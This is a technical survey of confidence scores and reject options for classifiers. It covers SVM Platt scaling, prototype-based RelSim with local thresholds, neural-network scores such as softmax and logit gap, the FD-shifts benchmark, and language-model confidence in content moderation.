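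They compared the two programs on two data sets, with 110 SVM settings for each, after correcting the error in the targets to make the comparison fair. On the first data set, sonar signals, both programs reached the same loss. On the second, called shuttle, Platt's program produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit and the new program produced none. The average final loss differed by only 0.5% (158.62 against 157.83), but on some settings Platt's program did not return a decent solution. LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, has included the new program since release 2.6. Anyone who reimplements Platt scaling from the original description may reintroduce the faults.

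Platt scaling fits a sigmoid, but the true relation between f and the probability may have another shape. Isotonic regression avoids that assumption by allowing any non-decreasing curve, but it needs more data. Platt scaling also applies the same curve to all inputs. If f = 1 corresponds to a 5% risk of error for moles on the back and a 25% risk for moles on the scalp, both groups get the same estimated risk, somewhere between the two.

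### More than two classes

An SVM separates two classes. To handle more classes, a developer can train one SVM for each pair, which takes 3 SVMs for three classes and 190 for twenty. After Platt scaling, the SVM for classes i and j gives a value r_ij, the probability of class i given that the input belongs to i or j.

The simplest way to combine these values is to let each SVM vote for a class and use each class's share of the votes as its probability. This discards most of the information. For example, with three classes, a class that wins both of its comparisons gets a probability of 2/3 whether it wins them narrowly or easily.

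Hastie and Tibshirani (1998), in *Classification by pairwise coupling*, proposed looking for a single set of class probabilities that agrees with all the pairwise values as well as possible. If the class probabilities are p_i and p_j, the pairwise value should be

r_ij = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If the class probabilities are 0.6 for "benign", 0.3 for "melanoma" and 0.1 for "other", the pairwise probabilities are 0.67 (benign against melanoma), 0.86 (benign against other) and 0.75 (melanoma against other). Coupling recovers the class probabilities from these pairwise ones. Hastie and Tibshirani compare their model to the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of contests between pairs.

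Pairwise estimates from separately trained SVMs are rarely this consistent. For example, they may favor benign over melanoma, melanoma over other, and other over benign, each with probability 0.6. No set of class probabilities reproduces all three values, and a method that treats the classes alike must assign one third to each. Wu, Lin and Weng (2004), in *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, gave two ways to find compromise probabilities, both by solving a system of linear equations. In their analysis and experiments, both were more stable than voting and than the method of Hastie and Tibshirani.

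Coupling does not fix a more basic weakness, which is that some of the SVMs never trained on the input's true class. For example, the SVM that separates melanoma from the "other" class never trained on benign moles, but it still returns a value for one, and the calculation includes that value.

Researchers have tried to avoid the sigmoid by training several SVMs, each with a different ratio between the penalties for errors in the two classes. The ratio at which an input's predicted label changes indicates its class probability. Duarte Silva (2025) warns that this method, too, is hard to extend beyond two classes, and that direct generalisations can give unstable results.

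### Prototypes and relative similarity

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) represents each class by one or more prototypes, which are points in the same space as the inputs. A new input gets the label of the nearest prototype, so the prototypes divide the space into regions that each have a single label. A doctor can look at a prototype as a typical benign or malignant case, which is one reason the method is popular in biomedicine.

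Training moves the prototypes to reduce errors. For a training example, let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the example's own class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. A common version, generalised LVQ, lowers the sum over all examples of

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

or of an increasing function of this fraction. The fraction is negative when the classifier labels the example correctly, and it approaches −1 as the example approaches its prototype.

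For a new input, nobody knows the true class. The classifier takes d⁺ as the distance to the nearest prototype, which supplies the label, and d⁻ as the distance to the nearest prototype with a different label. Relative similarity, or RelSim, is the same fraction with its sign reversed:

RelSim = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺)

RelSim is 0 on the boundary between two classes and 1 exactly on a prototype. It depends only on the ratio of the two distances. If d⁻ is nine times d⁺, RelSim is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8.

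RelSim takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes the distance to every prototype to find the nearest. The score adds only a subtraction, an addition and a division. It needs no stored data beyond the prototypes and no fitted curve, whereas Platt scaling requires labelled scores to fit A and B. Choosing a rejection threshold for RelSim still requires held-out labelled data.

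The experiments below use three further versions of LVQ. Shared-metric LVQ (GMLVQ) learns how much each feature and each combination of features should count in the distance. Local-metric LVQ (LGMLVQ) learns a separate distance for each prototype. Probabilistic LVQ (RSLVQ) treats the data as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions around the prototypes and estimates the probability of each class, the largest of which can serve as its confidence score. Fischer and colleagues caution that these estimates may also be wrong, because RSLVQ's training does not aim to model how the data are distributed.

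### Inputs far from the training data

The difference between the two geometric scores is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the prototypes of two classes are at −1 and +1, LVQ uses squared distances, and a linear SVM has learned f(x) = x. Then RelSim is 2x / (x² + 1) for positive x. The table also gives the Platt probability with A = −2 and B = 0.

| Input x | SVM score f | Platt probability | RelSim |
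|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

At x = 100, the input is unlike either class. The linear SVM gives it the highest confidence in the table, because f keeps growing with distance from the boundary. RelSim falls to 0.02, because an input 99 units from one prototype and 101 from the other is about equally far from both. An SVM with a curved boundary behaves differently. With the common Gaussian kernel, an input's similarity to every support vector approaches zero far from the data, so f approaches the constant b, and confidence is low only if b is close to zero.

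RelSim thus gives low scores to both ambiguous inputs and outliers, which is convenient for a reject option, but it does not distinguish between them. The inputs at 0.01 and 100 have the same score, although the first lies between the classes and the second lies far outside both.

Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues, in *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* (2024), describe exactly which inputs a RelSim threshold accepts. With two prototypes, the accepted inputs for each class form a ball. Let D be the distance between the prototypes and θ the threshold. Along the line through the prototypes, the ball reaches towards the rival prototype by

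D × (θ − 1 + √(1 − θ²)) / 2θ

and away from it by

D × (1 − θ + √(1 − θ²)) / 2θ.

For D = 2 and θ = 0.8, these lengths are 0.5 and 1, so the classifier accepts inputs between 0.5 and 2 for the class at +1, which matches the table.

A limitation is that the size of the ball depends on the distance between the prototypes and not on how widely the training data spread around them. If all the training examples of the positive class lie between 0.95 and 1.05, an input at 1.9 is clearly an outlier, but its RelSim is 0.82 and the classifier accepts it.

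With a learned metric, an outlier can receive the highest possible RelSim. Suppose each input has two features and the prototypes are at (−1, 0) and (+1, 0). Only the first feature helps to separate the classes, so the learned metric gives the second a weight of zero. An input at (1, 1000) then has a distance of 0 to the positive prototype and a RelSim of 1. With ordinary squared distances, its RelSim would be 0.000002. The learned metric would give the same score even if the second feature were a laboratory value that is impossible in a living patient.

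Brinkrolf and colleagues observed this effect in the adrenal tumour data that Fischer and Wollstadt also used, which has 32 steroid measurements per patient. They took patients whom a shared-metric LVQ classifier had accepted and added random noise to some of their measurements. Whether the classifier then rejected a patient depended on which measurements had changed, and the pattern matched the weights of the learned metric. Without the learned metric, noise in any measurement was likely to produce an outlier. When they added the strongest noise they tested to a single measurement, the classifier rejected only about 29% of these patients. With five altered measurements, it rejected about 68%.

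A metric should ignore irrelevant features if the only goal is the right label. But an extreme value in an ignored feature may still matter for safety, because it can be a sign of a broken sensor or of a kind of patient missing from the training data. A developer can check for such values separately, with a range check on the raw features or with distances in the original space.

### One threshold or several

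Using a single global threshold means assuming that a given score indicates the same risk everywhere. Fischer and colleagues built an artificial data set, the "pearl necklace", to show how this assumption fails. It has five classes in a row, some compact and others spread out. The second class is centred at 44 with a standard deviation of 20, and the third at 85 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

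This example assumes that the prototypes sit at the class centres and considers only positions along the row. Some inputs from the wide second class fall in the third region, where the classifier mislabels them. A RelSim threshold of 0.9 works well there because it accepts inputs between about 80.5 and 87.8, a range that includes the whole compact class and excludes most of the mislabelled inputs. In the second region, the same threshold accepts only inputs between about 36 and 52, roughly 30% of the second class. A lower threshold would keep more of the second class but accept more mislabelled inputs in the third region.

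A local reject option sets a separate threshold for each prototype's region. With one prototype per class, this gives one threshold per predicted class. Choosing the thresholds together is difficult because the trade-off between rejecting errors and rejecting correct predictions differs by region.

Within one region, the developer sorts the labelled examples by score and raises the threshold from the bottom. Passing an error costs nothing, while passing a right answer adds one false reject. The only thresholds worth considering are therefore those that stop just short of the next right answer. For each of them, the developer notes how many errors the region catches in total. Fischer and colleagues give an example with three regions:

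| Region | Errors caught with 0 false rejects | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The developer can catch six errors without rejecting any right answers. Rejecting three right answers, one from each region, raises the number of errors caught to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Rejecting all three from region 3 raises it to 3 + 2 + 20 = 25. Each threshold in the first combination is a sensible choice for its own region, but together they catch far fewer errors for the same number of right answers rejected.

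This example has only 48 combinations of thresholds, but the number multiplies with every additional prototype. Dynamic programming avoids checking them all by adding one region at a time and keeping only the best total for each number of false rejects. Let E_j(i) be the number of errors that region j catches with i false rejects. The best total for the first j regions with n false rejects is then

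opt(n, j) = the largest value of opt(n − i, j − 1) + E_j(i), over all possible i.

In the example, regions 1 and 2 together can catch at most 5, 6, 9 and 11 errors with 0, 1, 2 and 3 false rejects respectively. For a total of three false rejects across all three regions, the program compares 11 + 1, 9 + 2, 6 + 10 and 5 + 20, and picks the largest sum, 25. Examining the regions in a different order would give the same result.

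The exact method's running time grows with the square of the number of examples, so Fischer and colleagues also propose a faster, greedy approximation. It raises the threshold in whichever region offers the largest immediate gain. When regions tie, it looks further ahead. It also checks whether putting all the false rejects into a single region would do better. In the example, a first false reject gains one error in any region. With a lookahead of two, region 3 gains nine errors while the others gain three and four, so the method chooses region 3 and reaches 25 errors at three false rejects.

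Early greedy choices can make the method miss the best combination later. At six false rejects, the greedy method catches 30 errors, with one false reject in region 1, two in region 2 and three in region 3. Three each in regions 1 and 3, and none in region 2, would have caught 9 + 2 + 20 = 31. In tests by Fischer and colleagues, the greedy and exact methods produced nearly identical curves. The exact method did better only in short stretches on two data sets, mostly where the classifier was already rejecting a large share of the inputs.

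Both methods weight all errors equally and all false rejects equally. In the example, the best choice puts all the extra false rejects in region 3. If that region corresponds to one predicted diagnosis, all the additional reviews fall on patients with that prediction. Local thresholds also need enough labelled errors in every region, because a threshold that catches two errors in a sample may do so by chance.

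### Experiments on LVQ rejection

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing tested these ideas in a series of studies during the 2010s. The first, *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization* (2014), compared RelSim with three other geometric rules. One rule used the distance to the class boundary. Another used only the distance to the nearest prototype, which should identify outliers. The last combined both distances, with a threshold for each.

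The combined rule was best in nearly every case, but finding its two thresholds took an exhaustive search. RelSim and the distance to the boundary usually came close with much less effort. The exceptions were Tecator, a set of meat spectra, with plain LVQ, and Haberman, a set of breast cancer patient records, with plain and probabilistic LVQ. The distance to the nearest prototype did poorly on all the data sets. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous inputs. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about RelSim's main theoretical advantage over an SVM's distance, which is that it gives low scores to inputs far from the data.

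The larger study of local thresholds used two artificial data sets and four real ones. Fischer and colleagues divided each data set into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They gave LVQ one prototype per class and set its thresholds on the training data. They compared it with an SVM using Platt scaling and pairwise coupling from LIBSVM, and plotted accuracy on the answered inputs against coverage.

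The true class probabilities, and therefore the best possible reject option, are known for the artificial data. On two overlapping clusters, global and local thresholds did equally well, and every version of LVQ matched the optimum until it had rejected about a quarter of the inputs. On the pearl necklace dataset, local thresholds greatly improved shared-metric and probabilistic LVQ, though neither reached the optimum. Local-metric LVQ reached it with either kind of threshold, because using a separate distance measure for each prototype already puts the scores on comparable scales.

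| Real data set | Task | LVQ compared with the SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Tecator, 215 meat samples | High or low fat content, from 100 spectral bands | Local-metric and probabilistic LVQ about equal; shared-metric LVQ less accurate |
| Image segmentation, 2,310 image patches | Seven outdoor categories such as grass and cement, from 19 features | SVM better, with 97% accuracy against 95% for local-metric LVQ before rejection |
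| Haberman, 306 patients | Survival for more than five years after breast cancer surgery, from 3 features | Equal up to 25% rejection; shared-metric and local-metric LVQ better beyond that |
| COIL, 1,440 images | Twenty objects seen from different angles, from 30 features | LVQ slightly less accurate before rejection |

LVQ trailed the SVM most clearly on image segmentation, where using one prototype per class limited it to a simpler boundary than the SVM's. Rejecting 10% of the inputs raised the accuracy of local-metric LVQ by three percentage points, but this does not cancel the SVM's lead, since the SVM can reject inputs too. On COIL, local-metric LVQ reached 100% accuracy after rejecting fewer than 2% of the images, and shared-metric LVQ did so after rejecting fewer than 10%. Probabilistic LVQ did worse on COIL, although it was the only version that produced its own probability estimates.

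Local thresholds helped the simpler models most and made little difference to models that were already accurate, which suggests that a developer can choose between a better metric and more thresholds. Small differences on the smaller data sets are inconclusive, because one percentage point on Tecator is about two meat samples. In *Efficient rejection strategies for prototype-based classification*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015) found that RelSim and related scores gave results comparable to SVM rejection where LVQ suited the task, and in some cases better.

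The medical test used data from the 147 adrenal tumour patients. In each of 1,000 random divisions, Fischer and colleagues trained a shared-metric LVQ classifier on 90% of the patients and tested it on the rest. At rejection rates up to 10%, global and local thresholds gave almost the same accuracy. At higher rates, local thresholds did better and roughly matched the SVM. Averaging over 1,000 divisions smooths the curves, but every division used the same 147 patients, with only about 15 in each test group.

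The LVQ model used 2 prototypes, one per class, while the SVM used about 31 support vectors on average. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference in size, because LVQ also stores its learned metric. For 32 measurements, the metric can contain 528 different numbers, which brings the LVQ model to about 590 numbers, against roughly 1,000 for the SVM. LVQ's readability is a more convincing advantage, because a doctor can compare a patient with one typical benign and one typical malignant profile and see from the metric which steroids matter. LVQ also handled the 56 missing measurements by leaving them out of the distance, while the SVM needed substitute values.

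### Later work on LVQ rejection

Fischer extended the work in her 2016 dissertation by treating the choice of local thresholds as a knapsack problem, in which one picks the items with the greatest total value within a limit. Here the limit is on the number of false rejects, and the value is the number of errors caught. She also applied local thresholds to decision trees, where each leaf takes the place of a prototype's region.

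The dissertation also uses confidence scores to guide learning after deployment. One method adds or removes prototypes according to how certain the classifier is. Another uses confidence scores to combine a fixed classifier with one that keeps learning. Learned metrics make these scores harder to compare because the two classifiers may represent the same input differently, so a RelSim of 0.8 in one may not mean the same as 0.8 in the other. Fischer tested the combination on detecting road surfaces in camera images.

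Brinkrolf and colleagues addressed RelSim's inability to tell ambiguous inputs from outliers. For two classes, they define a region shaped like two cones joined at their bases, with a prototype at each tip. They classify a rejected input as borderline if it falls inside this region and as an outlier otherwise. In the one-dimensional example with a threshold of 0.8, the input at 0.01 is borderline and the input at 100 is an outlier, although their RelSim is the same.

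They tested the rule on artificial patients made from the adrenal tumour data. Blending the measurements of an accepted benign and an accepted malignant patient in similar proportions produced borderline cases 76% to 82% of the time and outliers less than 0.2% of the time. Adding strong noise to several measurements mostly produced outliers. On the real patients, raising the threshold at first rejected only borderline cases. Outliers began to appear at about 0.7, and rejecting the first few improved accuracy, but rejecting more did not. The rule covers only two classes at a time. It can label an input an outlier only after RelSim has rejected it, so it misses any outlier that RelSim accepts because of its learned metric.

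## Confidence from neural networks and language models

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer turns the features into one logit per class. Developers can compute several confidence scores from the logits with very little extra computation, because the network already produces them to choose a label. Other scores take more computation because they require running the network repeatedly or training a second model to judge its answers. Users can also ask a language model how sure it is.

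### Scores from a single pass

Suppose a network sorts photographs of moles into "benign", "melanoma" and "other". Mole A gets logits of 2, 1 and −1, which softmax turns into 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Mole B gets logits of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which become 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154. The network labels both moles benign, but five common scores differ on which answer is safer. In the table, p is a softmax value, z is a logit, and the subscripts (1) and (2) mark the largest and second-largest values.

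| Score | Formula | Mole A | Mole B | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | p₍₁₎ | 0.705 | 0.691 | A |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | −Σ p ln p | 0.71 | 0.83 | A |
| Largest logit | z₍₁₎ | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie |
| Logit gap | z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |
| Geometric margin | d₍₁₎ − d₍₂₎, where d = z ÷ weight length | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |

The maximum softmax probability depends on all the rival classes, so having two moderate rivals lowers the confidence for mole B. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, from 0 when one class has all of it to ln 3, or about 1.10, when three classes share it equally. The largest logit does not depend on the rivals, and the logit gap depends only on the closest one. With just two classes, softmax, entropy and the gap always rank answers in the same order, because all three then depend only on the gap.

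The geometric margin applies the SVM's distance from a boundary to neural networks. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) treats everything before the last layer as a fixed way of computing features. Each logit is then a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and dividing it by the length of the class's list of weights gives a distance in feature space. The table assumes lengths of 2, 1.25 and 1 for the three classes. If the length for melanoma were 0.8 instead, mole A would have a melanoma distance of 1.25 against 1.0 for benign, and the margin would support a different label from the network's. A developer who uses this score has to decide which label to report in such cases.

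The logit gap has attracted recent interest, but Liang and colleagues trace it to a 1989 system for reading handwritten digits, which used it to decide which inputs to reject.

*Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a paper on answering questions about video and sound, explains that ranking predictions by maximum softmax probability is optimal if that probability equals each prediction's true chance of being correct. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that the two are equal for every input.

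### Why the scale of the logits matters

If a developer doubles every logit, the labels stay the same, but the maximum softmax probability becomes 0.879 for mole A and 0.909 for mole B, so mole B now ranks as the safer answer. The entropy ranking also reverses, with 0.38 for mole A and 0.37 for mole B. The logit gap doubles for both moles, so their order by gap does not change. Scaling up the logits increases the closest rival's weight relative to the others, and Liang and colleagues prove that the softmax ranking approaches the ranking by logit gap as the scale grows.

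The scale matters in practice because temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by one number. *Knowing When to Answer* and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) both describe this correction as leaving the ranking of inputs by softmax confidence unchanged. That is true for two classes, but with three the ranking can change, as the example of the two moles shows. The change may still be small on real data, as it was in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 test.

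To show how the rankings differ, Liang and colleagues used artificial data in which four classes form overlapping clusters around a common centre. At 80% coverage, the geometric margin rejected points along the boundaries between classes. Softmax mainly rejected points near the centre, where all four classes meet, and accepted some points almost exactly on a boundary. Liang and colleagues prefer the margin because a small shift in the data could push those points into the wrong class.

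The example is less favourable to margins than it looks. Given how the clusters were generated, multiplying the logits by about 6.7 and then applying softmax gives the true class probabilities. Softmax at that scale therefore gives the best possible ranking, which a margin can only match. The advantage of a margin is that it doesn't require finding the right scale.

On real images the difference can be large. Liang and colleagues tested EVA, a network that correctly labels 88.8% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the average selective risk over all coverage levels up to 10%, the range that matters to a very cautious user.

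| Test data | Logit gap | Geometric margin | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.16% | 0.27% | 3.20% |
| ImageNet plus images from unknown classes | 1.04% | 1.20% | 13.1% |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 1.63% | 1.63% | 1.45% |
| Amazon reviews, sorted by sentiment | 1.11% | 1.13% | 1.14% |

Margins thus removed most of the confident errors on ImageNet but only matched softmax on wildlife photographs and reviews, which were classified by other networks. Averaged across all coverage levels, the advantage on ImageNet was smaller, with a selective risk of 2.4% for each margin score and 3.4% for softmax. Since all three scores come from the same forward pass, a developer can compute them all on held-out data and keep the best.

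### Repeated predictions

Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules, because training starts from random values and usually uses the examples in random order. The rules give the same answers where there are enough clear examples to constrain them. Where examples are few or contradictory, many rules fit equally well, so the networks may give different answers. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the data did not determine the answer.

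To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks from different starting values, averages their softmax outputs for each class, and uses the largest average as the confidence score. Suppose three networks give "benign" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 for one mole, and 0.65 each for another. The confidence score is 0.65 for both moles, although the networks disagree only about the first.

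A developer can measure the disagreement itself by subtracting the average entropy of the individual outputs from the entropy of their average. This gives 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 for the first mole and zero for the second. Researchers call the result mutual information and often use it to measure epistemic uncertainty. However, Young's results showed that agreement between outputs does not prove that an answer is safe.

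Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass runs a slightly different network. The developer then averages the outputs, as in an ensemble. This works only for networks that contain dropout.

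Rabanser proposes estimating confidence from checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers routinely save during training. Each copy classifies the new input, and the score measures how often the copies disagree with the final label, giving more weight to later disagreements. If a network has classified a mole as benign since the second of ten checkpoints, the label is probably stable, but if it was still changing at the ninth, it deserves less trust. Rabanser says such instability often reflects overlap between classes.

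| Method | Full training runs | Stored copies | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 50 samples | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 checkpoints | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The number of passes matters most in a vehicle. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds and the computer can't run several at once, 50 passes take one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. A hospital that analyses images overnight has ample time for 50 passes.

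Rabanser reports that checkpoints can take as much compute to run as an ensemble but take far less to train, and that they gave the best trade-offs between coverage and accuracy on standard benchmarks. But all checkpoints come from one training run, and late ones tend to be small variations on a single solution. Separate runs can reach quite different solutions, so an ensemble can reveal disagreements that checkpoints don't.

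### Scores learned by a second model

ConfidNet (2019) is a separate small network, attached to the classifier, that estimates the softmax value of the true class instead of the winning class. If the classifier gives a melanoma 0.8 for "benign" and 0.2 for "melanoma", the maximum softmax probability is a misleading 0.8, while the value for the true class is 0.2. If the value for the true class is above 0.5, the classifier's answer is right.

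In use, ConfidNet has to estimate this value from the classifier's features. It learns to do so from labeled examples, which must include enough of the classifier's errors. An accurate classifier makes few errors on its training data, so ConfidNet has few to learn from.

Other methods train the classifier and the rejector together. SelectiveNet has one output for the label and another for whether to answer. Training minimises the error on accepted examples, with a penalty if coverage falls below a target the developer sets in advance. Without the penalty, the network could lower its error by rejecting nearly everything. A third output learns to label every example, including rejected ones, so that the shared features remain useful for the whole task.

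Self-adaptive training instead adds a "no answer" class. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training example and trains the network to assign the extra class to examples whose predictions are unsettled. This starts only after an initial period of ordinary training, because early predictions are unsettled for every example.

Training a network to produce a confidence score does not reliably give better results than computing one from its logits. Liang and colleagues trained SelectiveNet and compared its learned score with scores computed from the same network's logits. On CIFAR-10, the learned score did about as well as the logit gap and better than softmax, but on ImageNet it did worse than all the logit-based scores.

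### The FD-shifts benchmark

Until 2022, researchers had rarely tested these methods against each other. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, identified four research traditions that claimed to make classifiers safer but used different tests:

- Misclassification detection measured how well a score separated right answers from wrong ones, usually without counting a method's effect on accuracy.
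- Out-of-distribution detection tested whether a score could recognise inputs from new classes, even if the goal was to catch the classifier's errors.
- Selective classification measured risk and coverage, mostly on data similar to the training data.
- Predictive uncertainty quantification used measures such as log loss, which mix ranking with calibration.

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-shifts, compared methods from all four traditions by AURC. It used six sets of images, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. The tests covered ordinary test data, artificially corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. For example, an ape of a species missing from the training photographs is a new variety, and the classifier should still label it "ape". They ran the tests on convolutional networks, a long-established design for images, and on a vision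 transformer, a newer design that they had pretrained on ImageNet.

No method beat softmax across the whole range of failures. The table shows some results for convolutional networks, with AURC given as average selective risk in per cent. The shifted wildlife photographs come from new camera locations, and the shifted tissue samples come from a new hospital.

| Score | Wildlife, usual | Wildlife, shifted | Tissue, usual | Tissue, shifted | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
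|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 28.9 |
| Same, averaged over 50 dropout samples | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 26.9 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 29.0 |
| Largest logit | 9.0 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 8.8 | 31.2 |

ConfidNet was better than softmax on tissue samples, but more than doubled the risk on wildlife photographs. Dropout helped in five of the six columns, but for the vision transformer on tissue from the new hospital, averaging over dropout samples raised the risk from 6.3% to 30.4%. A developer who tested only on samples from the original hospital would have seen a slight improvement from dropout.

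The main exception to softmax's success was inputs from new classes, especially classes very different from the known ones, such as a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The largest logit and a distance between features worked best on these inputs, but neither was reliable on the other kinds of failure.

Whether ConfidNet outperformed dropout also depended on the measure. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separated errors from correct answers better, as measured by AUROC. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, by enough to give it the lower (better) AURC. Because AURC is sensitive to a few confident errors, small differences in these results mean little.

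Jaeger and colleagues also tested whether measures of epistemic uncertainty detect the failures they are meant to detect. In theory, mutual information should work better on new classes, where the network lacks knowledge, and average entropy should work better on ordinary data, where classes overlap. Average entropy was generally better on ordinary data, as expected, but mutual information had no advantage on new classes, so the names of the measures are a poor guide to which one to use.

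### A rounding error in the baseline

The benchmark also revealed a rounding error that makes softmax look worse than it is. Computers usually store a network's outputs as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If the winning logit leads by 17, the softmax value differs from 1 by about 0.00000004, and the computer rounds it to exactly 1. A lead of 25 also gives exactly 1, so the score cannot rank one answer above the other.

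This happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers, with the same network and labels, reduced the share to 2% and raised the AUROC for errors from 0.86 to 0.95. The effect was slight on the convolutional networks because their logits were less extreme. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. The logit gap avoids the problem because it does not involve softmax. A new score that beats softmax by a few points may owe its advantage to this fault, so the precision is worth checking first.

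### Comparisons since 2025

Later work has mostly confirmed that softmax confidence is hard to replace. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reviews careful evaluations in which elaborate alternatives rarely detected errors better than softmax. It also covers a comparison on medical images under distribution shift, in which no single score was best in every case. According to the paper, simple corrections after training can often fix softmax's remaining weaknesses.

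One explanation, from *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), is that feature-based scores mostly measure how well the classes separate, which softmax already reflects. In principle, such scores could add a lot to softmax. One of the paper's networks describes each image with 768 features, and for any given image, small changes to the features affect the maximum softmax probability along only one direction and leave it the same along the other 767. In the paper's tests, comparing an image with examples of its predicted class instead of all examples improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the feature score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax.

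They therefore kept only the part of the features not explained by the main differences between images, and added a score based on it to softmax. On five networks and many kinds of shifted images, the combination matched or improved the e-AURC of softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. Gains were largest where softmax ranked poorly. For example, of two versions of the same network, the one with the worse softmax ranking gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08.

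These results partly revise the 2022 conclusion. Replacing softmax is still risky, but combining it with a carefully chosen second score seems to do little harm and sometimes helps. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) includes an earlier combined score among its baselines, along with the logit gap, which it describes as robust to changes of scale. For a new image classifier, the maximum softmax probability at 64-bit precision and the logit gap are sensible starting points. A method that needs more computation should be used only if it outperforms both on the developer's own data.

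### A language model as a classifier

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use one as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt that describes the classes, gives each a short label such as "A" or "B", and asks the model to answer with one label. There are three common ways to get a confidence score.

The label-token probability is calculated from the logits that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary before producing one. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. If the labels "A" and "B" get 0.60 and 0.20, the developer ignores all other tokens and divides 0.60 by the labels' total of 0.80, which gives "A" a confidence of 0.75. This takes one pass through the model but requires access to the token probabilities.

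Stated confidence is a number that the model writes as part of its answer, for example "8" on a scale from 1 to 10. It works with any model. But the model generates the number in the same way as any other text, so it need not match the probability of the label.

Agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one when the developer asks the same question several times and the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. When the answer is a single label, agreement is a slow way to estimate the label-token probability. If that probability is 0.99, five answers will all agree about 95% of the time. With two labels and five answers, agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so most cases have tied scores.

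### Confidence in content moderation

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the three scores on content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag a text as harmful. The benchmark combines about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven existing collections. The items include hateful statements, harmful requests and harmless texts that sound dangerous. Hu tested six open general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

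The table shows each model's error rate on the items it still decides when a person reviews the 0%, 20% or 50% with the lowest label-token probability. It also gives the AURC for each type of score.

| Model | Error at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% | AURC, label token | AURC, stated | AURC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
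| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

The label-token probability ranked answers best for every model. Agreement among five answers was barely useful, with an AURC only 0.01 to 0.04 better than that of a random order.

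Human review helped some models much more than others. Sending half the items to a person cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the rest by two thirds, but OLMo-2-7B's by less than a quarter. Llama-3.1-8B still got a third of the remaining items wrong. Neither OLMo-2-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B would be safe as an automatic moderator at any coverage in the table.

The overall error rate also hides opposite faults. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Harmful texts are usually far rarer on real platforms than in this balanced test, so OLMo-2-7B's measured accuracy would be much higher there and Llama-3.1-8B's much lower.

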